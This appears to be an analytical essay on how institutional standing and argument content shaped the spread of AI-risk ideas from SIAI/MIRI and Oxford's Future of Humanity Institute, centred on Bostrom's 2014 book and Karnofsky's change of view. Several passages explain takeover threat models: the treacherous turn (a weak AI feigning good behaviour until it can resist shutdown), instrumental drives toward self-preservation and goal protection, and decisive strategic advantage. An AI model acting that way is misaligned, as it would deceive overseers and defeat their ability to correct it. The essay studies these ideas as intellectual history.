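# Institutional Credibility and Argument Content in the Spread of AI Risk Ideas

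## The question, the two institutes and the 2014 book

In July 2014, Oxford University Press (OUP) published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In it, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines more intelligent than people could take control of the future from humans, and that somebody should work out how to prevent this before such machines exist. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and directed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The book became a bestseller, and technology billionaires, large funders and legislators took up its subject.

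The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, had been making the book's central claims for over a decade before it came out, with far less notice. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Would the same warnings have reached the same people without Oxford? How much of their spread came from who Bostrom was and who published him, rather than from what he wrote?

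### SIAI and FHI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They first meant to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself, then came to think it might be catastrophic, and by 2005 the institute had turned to that danger. It made its case mostly outside academic journals. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a large collection of online essays on rationality, and SIAI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

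Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed SIAI staff in February 2011. According to his notes, SIAI spent around $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from one investor, Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000, while some of the visiting fellows got room, board and $1,500 a month. The notes list no university post for any of them. Two of the staff were trying to place the group's ideas in academic publications, and the staff said this was to improve their prestige and their engagement with other intellectuals. They said so in their first answer, before Karnofsky had raised any doubt about their credibility. So three years before Bostrom's book, SIAI had itself concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it lacked standing, meaning the credibility an author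 gets from a post, degree, record or employer, regardless of what the text says.

The name change was at least partly a product of the same effort. Singularity University had bought the Summit in December 2012, and the immediate reason for a new name was to avoid confusion between the two organisations. But MIRI (2013) also reported that researchers, when asked, said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and it listed university centres with suitably general names as models. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* adds that Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, later got credit for making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. SIAI's standing was already rising, so even without the Oxford connection it would not have stayed as it was in 2011.

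By 2003 Bostrom had come to Oxford's philosophy faculty as a postdoctoral fellow. He learned through a colleague that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), recounts that Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of that money paid to set up FHI, which sat within the philosophy faculty and the school that Martin's gift created.

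FHI was not rich. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and the early staff at three salaried researchers besides the director. The funding came to roughly £200,000 a year, less than SIAI was spending in 2011. FHI also had other money, including from a European Union project on human enhancement, and a second grant of £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 improved its finances considerably. Still, for most of the years before the book, a difference in budgets does little to explain why people listened to one institute and not the other.

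Oxford gave FHI discipline, time and protection from ridicule. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and its researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", in Sandberg's phrase, sometimes on topics they thought less important. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion*, a profile of Bostrom, notes that he had no teaching duties. In a joking poem from 2018, Bostrom, who had by then run the institute for thirteen years, wrote that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule", because the superhero costumes blend in with the academic gowns.

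If the Oxford name gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) credibility, it did so among people outside the university. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes an Oxford academic from another department whose impression was that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", and Oxford closed FHI in 2024.

The two institutes were linked from the start. In the 1990s Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically change human biology and lifespan), and Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. In 2006 FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, grew out of it. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008. That year OUP published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom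 and Milan Ćirković, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also co-wrote the paper "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", and Ough treats their co-authorship as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

The 2008 chapter deserves more attention than Ough gives it. OUP published a version of the argument under Yudkowsky's own name six years before *Superintelligence*, and it caused no comparable stir. This makes it hard to believe that the publisher's name was enough, though it does not show that the name was worthless, since the chapter appeared in an edited academic volume and *Superintelligence* was aimed at general readers.

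By January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* named SIAI and FHI together as the bodies investigating "friendly" AI, and said that most researchers on general AI had not dealt with the subject. In his review essay *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's collected writings together. There is no purely Berkeley version of the ideas to compare with a purely Oxford one.

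### The claims in outline

If people built a machine that was better than they are at designing machines, it could design a still better one, which could do the same. Machines might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in little time. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted Good's passage in an essay on the subject.

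Such a machine need not have goals that people would approve of. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of skill at reaching goals can in principle be combined with almost any goal. A third claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, makes the situation worse. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually achieve it better if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents others from changing its aims. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system told to improve the output of a paperclip factory. After making itself very capable, it turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip manufacturing. People are harmed because they are in the way, not because the system bears them any ill will.

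As Sandberg puts them, the two theses on goals suggest that high intelligence does not guarantee moral behaviour and that dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers prevent it. Neither implies that every advanced system will be hostile. If all three claims hold, the engineering problem is to find out how to get a very capable AI system to pursue what people want (the value alignment problem) before anyone builds one. Bostrom compares the position humans would be in to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

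One can reject the argument at any step. Improvement might be slow, with plenty of time to correct mistakes. Good goals might be easy to instil. Or useful systems might not have goals of the relevant kind at all, which is close to what Eric Drexler argued in 2019 while at FHI.

### From a chapter to a book

Bostrom's 2014 book on AI began in 2009 as a book on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. An early manuscript existed by January 2011, and FHI circulated it among attendees of its first conference on AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was newly founded, gave a talk there. A study group at FHI discussed the book as Bostrom wrote it. FHI also hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

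OUP became involved late. *The Bookseller*, the British trade magazine, reported the purchase on 21 November 2013, according to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, which also names Keith Mansfield alongside the publisher. Mansfield was a commissioning editor for science books at OUP, according to MDWiki's *Keith Mansfield (writer)*. Bostrom had a draft nearly three years before OUP bought the book. The British edition appeared on 3 July 2014, less than eight months after the reported sale, and the American one on 1 September. OUP's editors may have improved the prose, but the main lines of the argument were in place without them. FHI contributed more to the argument, since it had paid for about five years of Bostrom's time.

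OUP's catalogue entry for the paperback of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2016) lists these reasons to buy it: it is a New York Times bestseller, it contains original material based on new research, its author is one of the leaders in the field, and it explains new terms for the general reader. Anyone asking about the counterfactual needs to know which of these reasons sells the book, although a publisher has no need to.

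### What the question is

At least six things could have carried the claims further in 2014 than before:

1. The author's post. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and Yudkowsky was not. But a post is only part of a person's standing. OUP's author note also credits Bostrom with some 200 publications and earlier teaching at Yale, so that Bostrom without Oxford would still have been a long way from Yudkowsky's position.
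2. The imprint, that is, the publisher's name on the book, which readers may take as a sign of quality.
3. Exposition: the same argument, set out more clearly, completely or carefully.
4. New arguments, which earlier writers had not made.
5. Famous endorsers. These can start an endorsement cascade, in which each person takes an idea seriously partly because earlier people did.
6. Timing. Machine learning was advancing quickly in the early 2010s after a long lull, and any decent book on the subject might have done well.

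The book's exposition and new arguments are part of its text, while its author's position, its publisher and its timing are external to it. Endorsements are harder to classify, because any of these other factors may have prompted the first one.

The causes can't be given percentage shares of the credit, because their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a busy executive would read a book on this subject only if an Oxford professor had written it or OUP had published it. Removing either credential would make no difference, but without both the executive would never hear the argument. The causes also affect one another. The Oxford post paid for the time spent on the exposition, and it presumably made the book easier to sell to a publisher. A question about what would have happened "without Oxford" therefore has to specify the alternative. It could mean Bostrom at another university, the same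 text from another publisher, or someone at SIAI writing the book instead, and the answers could well differ.

Without the Oxford connection, the claims might never have reached elites (people who control large sums, companies, laws or scientific agendas), or they might have reached them some years later, or reached different ones. The first possibility, taken strictly, is false, because Thiel was already paying for about half of SIAI's budget by 2011. In Karnofsky's notes, the staff also say that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none and became a donor. That is SIAI's own account, but the donations suggest that a few wealthy technologists did not need a book from Oxford. The remaining possibilities are a delay and a different audience, for instance one with many software investors but few legislators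 and established scientists. A delay would matter if the elites were making decisions about AI in the meantime.

People are reached when they encounter the claims, and persuaded when they come to accept or act on them. A respectable name might help only with reaching people, by getting the right ones to read a book, after which they judge the argument as they would have judged it from any other source. It might also help persuade them, because someone who cannot tell whether an argument about machine goals is sound may reasonably treat a professorship as some evidence that it is.

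No single kind of evidence settles all of this. Comparing Bostrom's text with earlier ones can show whether his arguments were new or clearer versions of old ones, but not whether readers cared. Readers' testimony is better evidence of what changed their minds, though people remember reasons more readily than they remember being impressed by an affiliation, and are happier to report them. Similar claims by other authors with other publishers come closer to a natural experiment, but those works also differ from the 2014 book in date and quality. Counts of citations, sales and grants can show when the ideas spread. They can't separate the book's effect from that of developments in machine learning in the same years. Experiments that show people the same text under different names do isolate the effect of standing, but their readers and subjects are quite different from a billionaire thinking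 about superintelligence. The closest test of the argument without an Oxford author is the book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published with a large commercial publisher in 2025, though by then Bostrom's book had been on sale for eleven years.

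## What the book added to earlier arguments

New arguments can explain the success of *Superintelligence* only if the book contained some. Most of its main claims were in print by 2012, several of them in Bostrom's papers. In the book, he stated them more precisely, connected them and answered more of the obvious objections. It is hard to decide whether this counts as new content.

### Who wrote what first

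I. J. Good set out the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He also raised the control problem there, in half a sentence that added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Yudkowsky was writing about the idea online by 1996, before SIAI existed. For SIAI he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), about which goals to give a very powerful machine, and then the 2008 chapter in the Oxford volume. For MIRI he wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Outside both institutes, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and the philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in 2010.

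Bostrom had also been publishing on the subject. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) offered what he called a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and he now describes it on his website as cursory notes. Two papers from 2012 were more careful. *The Superintelligent Will* dealt with the goals of intelligent machines, and *Thinking Inside the Box*, written with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, dealt with machines that only answer questions.

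| Idea | Earliest statement | SIAI/MIRI's version | What the 2014 book does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2013: what matters is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible | Separates effort from difficulty and distinguishes three speeds |
| Orthogonality | Informal in Bostrom, 2003; named in Bostrom, 2012 | Yudkowsky, 2008: possible minds vary enormously, so do not assume human motives | Restates the 2012 thesis |
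| Convergent instrumental goals | Omohundro, 2008 | Yudkowsky, 2008: an indifferent AI could still use the matter people are made of | Repeats the definition from Bostrom, 2012 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | The same text | Explains it and compares it with rivals |
| Treacherous turn | The 2014 book, under that name | Yudkowsky, 2008: a flawed goal can seem to work until circumstances change | Adds a machine that behaves well on purpose while it is weak |
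| Decisive strategic advantage | Bostrom's earlier papers on a "singleton", a single power in charge of the world | Yudkowsky, 2008: the first AI to improve itself quickly could outrun everyone | Defines the term and ties it to the speed of takeoff |
| Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools | Scattered: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, on oracles; Karnofsky, 2012, on tools | Mostly arguments that oracles and tools are not safe enough | Compares all four types |
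| Capability control and motivation selection | Chalmers, 2010: external and internal constraints | Yudkowsky's work on boxing an AI and on giving it friendly goals | Sorts eight methods under the two headings |

Bostrom's theses about goals directly reused earlier work. Omohundro had argued that almost any goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect itself, preserve its goals and gather resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. The statement of the thesis that Benthall (2017) quotes from that paper in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the takeoff argument, is identical to the one Goertzel quotes from the book. Of the five convergent goals Bostrom lists in 2014, only "technological perfection" lacks a close match among Omohundro's drives.

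Goertzel objects to the thesis because Bostrom says only that a "wide range" of goals would have these consequences, which could mean 10 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. He has a similar complaint about orthogonality, which Bostrom claims only "in principle". He points out that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, for a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken. Both complaints are fair, because neither thesis establishes how likely a dangerous machine is. But they apply equally to the 2012 paper, so they give no reason to think the book's argument was better or worse than the paper's.

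Coherent extrapolated volition is entirely Yudkowsky's idea. Very roughly, a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes that converge. Bostrom spends about six pages on the proposal, including reasons in its favour, and then discusses alternatives, such as telling the machine to do whatever is morally right or to do what its makers mean. His readers could therefore compare several proposals, whereas Yudkowsky's 2004 text presented only his own.

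The treacherous turn has the best claim to be new. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* credits the idea to Bostrom. Researchers might test a young AI in a confined setting and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. But a weak machine with bad goals also has a reason to behave well, since its makers could otherwise shut it down or change it, and it loses that reason once it is strong enough to resist them. Yudkowsky had warned in a 2008 chapter that a flawed goal might look fine in one setting and fail in another, but that kind of failure doesn't require the machine to hide anything. Bostrom's strategic version undermines the evidence from testing, because a safe machine and a patient dangerous one would both be expected to behave well.

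Goertzel sees no reason to think a machine is especially likely to turn on its makers, and suggests studying the conditions for such a turn in machines below human level. That would help with machines that turn by accident, but less with those that wait for an advantage, since a weak machine would not turn while it had nothing to gain. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much people can learn about strong systems from experiments on weak ones. Yudkowsky's earlier version of the warning raised that issue less sharply.

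Bostrom's book adds to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage more by linking it to the speed of takeoff than by naming it. He defines it as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will be under way at once, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead. The number of powers that emerge from the transition therefore depends on its speed, which is why the chapter on speed comes before the one on strategic advantage.

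Bostrom also classifies proposed solutions. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad aims on its own initiative. A tool is meant to be ordinary software, with no goals of its own. He divides methods of controlling such systems into limits on a machine's abilities and attempts to shape its motives. Limits on ability include confinement, incentives, stunted faculties and tripwires that detect trouble. Attempts to shape motives include explicit rules, modest ambitions, indirect methods such as Yudkowsky's, and enhancing a mind that already has decent motives.

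Bostrom invented few of these entries, but many people first respond to the subject by proposing one of them, usually the box or the tool. In his review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015), a policy scholar then at Arizona State University, says that Bostrom helps considerably to explain why the naive approaches would fail, and that most of the intuitively appealing ones are "surprisingly dangerous" on Bostrom's analysis.

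### The takeoff formula

The most mathematical piece of apparatus in the book concerns how fast a machine would go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom writes:

$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{Optimization power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Bostrom splits the effort into that of the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. The "crossover" comes when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, each gain in ability also adds to the effort going into the next gain.

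A small case shows how the formula behaves. Set intelligence at 1 when the machine matches a person, and suppose that from then on it does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals intelligence. Let recalcitrance also start at 1, and measure time in years. The results depend on what happens to recalcitrance as the machine improves:

| Recalcitrance | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
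|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | 2 | Infinite | – | – |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 | About 22,000 |
| Rises in step with intelligence (I) | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Rises with its square (I²) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

In every row, the machine improves itself through the same feedback loop, but only two rows show anything like an explosion. Self-improvement alone is therefore little reason to expect one, and the argument has to rest on reasons to think recalcitrance will be low.

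Bostrom gives several reasons why a machine's intelligence might increase quickly. Hardware may be easy to add, because a program that runs on a single PC could be scaled up thousands of times for about a million dollars. Knowledge may also be easy to add, because a machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at computer speed, could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if programmers were missing one key insight, finding it might take the machine from below human level to well above it in a single step. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

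Critics focused on these parts. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* asked why anybody would have a human-level machine that could read at great speed but had not yet read most of the internet. The participant reasoned that its makers would surely have used cheap hardware and free text before it reached that level. This is a strong objection to two of Bostrom's three reasons, and developers later trained language models on huge amounts of web text long before the models matched people at most work. Another comment there describes the chapter's arguments as too qualitative to show that AI would differ from other technologies.

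Bostrom works through a much faster case. Before the crossover, steady effort from outsiders doubles the system's ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as ability rises. He assumes this decline continues after the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and by the same equation the following ones take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Growth becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene before then.

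Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which Goertzel reprints in part, describes a similar pattern. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines do the work, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one, and then come six months, three months and six weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is mathematically the first row of the table, and Bostrom's doublings approach the same pattern. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also made the general point, comparing self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each fission sets off slightly more or slightly less than one other. Some of the vocabulary also predates the book. In a note to an SIAI chapter, Muehlhauser (2012) considered defining intelligence as a kind of optimization power.

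The formula is a notation, and Bostrom argues for a fast takeoff in the pages around it. He calls the formula "merely qualitative". Benthall points out that its quantities have no units, and the forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats Bostrom's thin account of intelligence as the biggest problem with his case. Without a way to measure intelligence, nobody can test which row of the table is right.

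Still, Bostrom's formula makes it easier to say what people disagree about. Brundage reports three doubts about takeoff, each concerning a different part of the formula. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the crossover because he thinks innovation is spread across so many people and tasks that no one project could improve much faster than the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found little sign that more funding speeds up a technology, so she doubts that more effort would raise the rate by much. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that growing complexity would make further gains in intelligence much harder, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance would rise steeply.

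Benthall uses the formula in the same way. He restates Bostrom's case as numbered propositions, then supposes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and shows that growth becomes roughly linear. Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance on the page after he introduces the formula, though Benthall says he never mentions it. Benthall's more interesting argument concerns prediction, which he takes to be part of any intelligent activity. A machine can make its calculations more accurate or faster only up to a limit, it cannot intelligently choose its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get better data from the outside world. This shows that improvement by rewriting software must stop somewhere, but not that it stops anywhere near human ability. As Benthall partly concedes, much of the argument doesn't apply to a machine that can buy hardware and collect data.

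### Four verdicts on originality

In *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that the book "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality" and that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the edge of academia. This description fits most of the table, but it leaves out the treacherous turn. It also makes Bostrom sound like an editor of other people's ideas, although he had written part of that earlier work himself.

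Goertzel goes further, saying that nearly all the book's core ideas appeared "previously or concurrently" in Yudkowsky's thinking. Later in the essay he says that Yudkowsky had voiced every one of the big ideas before, though he calls a related summary unfair to Bostrom, who contributed many details. The weaker claim holds up well, but the stronger one is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's own remark that Bostrom's case for instrumental goals is essentially Omohundro's. Goertzel knew the material unusually well, since he had debated Yudkowsky's circle for years and organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012. But he also builds the kind of general AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom warn about, and had published a critique of SIAI's "Scary Idea" in 2010, so he had some reason to present the book as a more polished version of the same idea.

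The harshest judgement comes from a reviewer for Doof Media, who had followed the subject for about a decade and found nothing new in the book. The reviewer wrote that Bostrom took many of its most interesting sections "almost verbatim" from Yudkowsky, but also that some of the strongest sections are direct quotations, which is different from copying without attribution. In the chapter on takeoff speed, Bostrom does quote a long passage from Yudkowsky about how people overrate the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, and he credits him by name with a reference. The closest unmarked repetitions that can be checked are of Bostrom's own work. He reuses the definition from 2012, and in the preface he writes that humans owe their position to clever brains, while other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. He had opened a short piece for the website Edge in 2009 with nearly the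 same contrast, using teeth instead of claws.

Doof Media's reviewer also thinks Bostrom included Hanson's scenario, a future economy of computer-simulated human minds, because Hanson is a professor and adds credibility. That may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that the book needed a chapter on what a world with many competing powers would be like. Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff, which could lead to such a world.

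The fourth verdict comes from the University of Oxford (2021), in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a submission to the UK's national assessment of research. Oxford stated that the book developed many of the field's core concepts, citing the orthogonality thesis and the different types of system, such as oracles and tools. It dated the underlying research from January 2013, but the orthogonality thesis had appeared under that name in 2012, the joint paper on oracles had appeared the same year, and the notion of a tool came from Karnofsky. Universities write these submissions to show that their research had large effects, and public money depends on the results. In the same submission, Oxford wrote more modestly that the book "served to consolidate arguments", a description the texts support much better.

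Praise on the cover is weaker evidence than any of these. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, called the book "original and well-argued" in a line that Bostrom reproduces on his website alongside praise from Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks all four for extensive discussions. Their praise may have been sincere, but they knew Bostrom and his ideas before they had a finished book to judge.

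Brundage, a policy scholar, compared Bostrom's book with the existing literature, which consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and a few books by journalists. He found it more up to date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive. He most valued its principles, terms and typologies, and its refutation of the view that everyone can safely ignore the subject for now. He was less impressed by the chapters on strategy. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage thought the principle hard to disagree with, but found little in the book about which technologies are dangerous or protective, or how to slow or speed them up. He added that none of the better control methods was close to something engineers could use.

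### Why exposition is hard to separate from content

Describing Bostrom's book as a clearer explanation of existing arguments can hide real differences in what a reader has reason to believe. Karnofsky too found the message familiar and the presentation clearer. Any difference in reception may therefore not be due only to clear writing and the Oxford name.

Someone who read Yudkowsky in 2008 might have thought that people could simply keep a dangerous machine in a box. If they later read Bostrom, found the box in a list of eight methods with its weaknesses spelled out, and changed their mind, they were responding to argument content, even if no claim in the book was new. The reply to their objection may have been in a forum thread for years, but they hadn't seen it, and an argument is weaker without that reply. Goertzel makes a related point about Chalmers, whose article he also considers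 short on new concepts. Chalmers showed that the vagueness of the word "intelligence" does not defeat the case for an explosion, as long as some of the abilities it covers can go on improving. That adds to the argument, even if it counts as exposition.

The strength of the claim also matters. Bostrom says in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong and that he placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately. Goertzel recalls that SIAI staff and their associates often argued that disaster was highly probable or even nearly certain. He suspects that Bostrom believed much the same, and thinks the careful wording makes a one-sided case look balanced. He may be right about the effect, but "this could well happen" is a weaker claim than "this will almost certainly happen" and needs less evidence. A scientist who had dismissed SIAI and then took Bostrom seriously may have been responding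 to his position as a professor, but could equally have been applying the same standard to a weaker claim.

A second difficulty is that some of SIAI's writings would not have existed in that form without Oxford, yet the comparison treats them as showing what the ideas looked like without it. Bostrom co-edited the volume containing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and most of the Sequences, which Goertzel contrasts with the book, began as posts on FHI's blog. The name "orthogonality thesis", which MIRI's staff and readers use constantly, came from Bostrom's paper.

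Ideas also moved in the other direction. Bostrom wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model of competition between AI projects, with Armstrong and Carl Shulman, a former SIAI researcher, and FHI published it as a technical report. The book has a section on the same kind of race. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, another former SIAI researcher, for discussions, and Shulman and Muehlhauser for especially detailed comments. He describes the boundary around the writing as "fairly permeable" and says that some ideas leaked out while he was writing and others came in.

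Publication dates can't settle who borrowed from whom. Yudkowsky's report on the economics of the intelligence explosion came out a year before the book, but two years after Bostrom's early manuscript began to circulate. Either man could have taken part of his analysis from the other, or both could have drawn on the same conversations.

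## A funder who judged the claims before and after the book

Holden Karnofsky judged nearly the same argument twice, once from each institute. SIAI's supporters introduced him to it in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and in 2012 he publicly declined to recommend SIAI. In 2014 he skimmed Bostrom's book, thought its message was much the same as SIAI's, and within a year accepted that the danger was real. By then he was helping to direct the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky recorded his reasons at the time, so readers can check his later account against what he wrote in 2011 and 2012.

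Karnofsky had encountered SIAI's claims seven years before the book came out. His case is therefore about what persuaded him, but it can't show whether Oxford helped the claims reach people.

### From 2007 to 2012

Karnofsky described his first reaction in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), a personal account he wrote while at Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell. He had found the subject fascinating, accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, and saw no particular reason to assume it would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge SIAI's ideas, so he looked at who supported them. The lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise seemed to him the most important fact about the institute. He took it to mean that strong counterarguments probably existed, even though he didn't know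 what they were.

The notes of his February 2011 interview with SIAI show that he reasoned this way at the time. Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views and had seen few "really knockdown answers" to their arguments. He suspected that this was because the people best placed to answer were ignoring them. He saw few patents, publications or commercial products, and he discounted SIAI's publications because they were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. The staff said they were trying to publish in journals and seeking more prestigious affiliations. They partly blamed the lack of results so far on changes of direction, such as Yudkowsky's decision to drop a programming language that they thought could have been impressive. Karnofsky said that as an outsider he would wait for the achievements, and the staff called this fair.

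In May 2011, Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had become an SIAI donor, by telephone. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb, and Amodei doubted the comparison. Amodei thought SIAI's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He said that there might be no bomb, or that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. His objection was to the content of the argument, so academic credentials would not have answered it.

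Karnofsky and Tallinn went on arguing by email until late June, mostly about an idea that Karnofsky later called "tool" AI. He asked Tallinn to imagine a very intelligent program that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of many possible actions, score them and display the best one, and a person would decide what to do. Tallinn replied that a trivial extra program could make this system act by itself, by repeatedly querying it and carrying out the answers. He also thought that Karnofsky had moved all the difficult problems into the part that made the predictions. They eventually traced their disagreement to how likely the first general AI was to be a tool of this kind. Karnofsky expected that it would be, though he agreed that even a tool would be enormously dangerous, since a person could use it to take control of the world. Tallinn put the chance that the first general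 AI would be a tool, and would stay one, below 10 per cent and probably below 1 per cent.

In one of these emails, Karnofsky said he would change his mind about SIAI if someone persuaded him on the arguments themselves, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among "people who ought to know better than I". A week later Tallinn sent him the classification of AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns from what Tallinn called Bostrom's upcoming book. Karnofsky had therefore seen part of the book's framework, under Bostrom's name, three years before OUP published it. It did not change his mind, but one sentence in an email is too little to test how the book itself would have affected him.

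The critique followed in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, Karnofsky made three objections to SIAI's case:

- Even a machine with a carefully checked "friendly" goal would probably be disastrous. Karnofsky put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent, because by SIAI's own reasoning a small error could be fatal and nobody could test the machine first.
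- SIAI ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose. An agent then carries the action out, while a tool shows its calculation to a person. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so SIAI needed to explain why advanced AI would be different.
- SIAI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. More limited AI systems might change the world, or solve the problem of friendliness, long before anyone built a general one.

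The rest of his critique concerned SIAI itself. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was about $541,000. He still saw too few endorsements, and he doubted that even Peter Thiel, SIAI's best-known donor, agreed with its specific views. He reasoned that SIAI should have been able to win more impressive support if it had argued such momentous claims well, so he was using endorsements to judge the arguments as well as the organisation.

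Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, read a draft of the critique and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones SIAI had not answered in "clear argumentative writing". In a comment below the published version, he added that before September 2011 anyone who wanted the basics in plain language had to read either an academic chapter by Yudkowsky or the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words. He and Yudkowsky published long replies that summer. Karnofsky thanked them but still considered SIAI's approach more dangerous than ordinary software development.

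### The reversal

Karnofsky says he began to change his mind in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SIAI's concerns, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. In January 2014 he and his staff began a brief investigation of the risks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists hadn't engaged with the arguments. In June Karnofsky wrote that the lack of activity probably wasn't due to justified confidence that no action was needed. He was therefore already changing his mind before OUP published *Superintelligence* in July.

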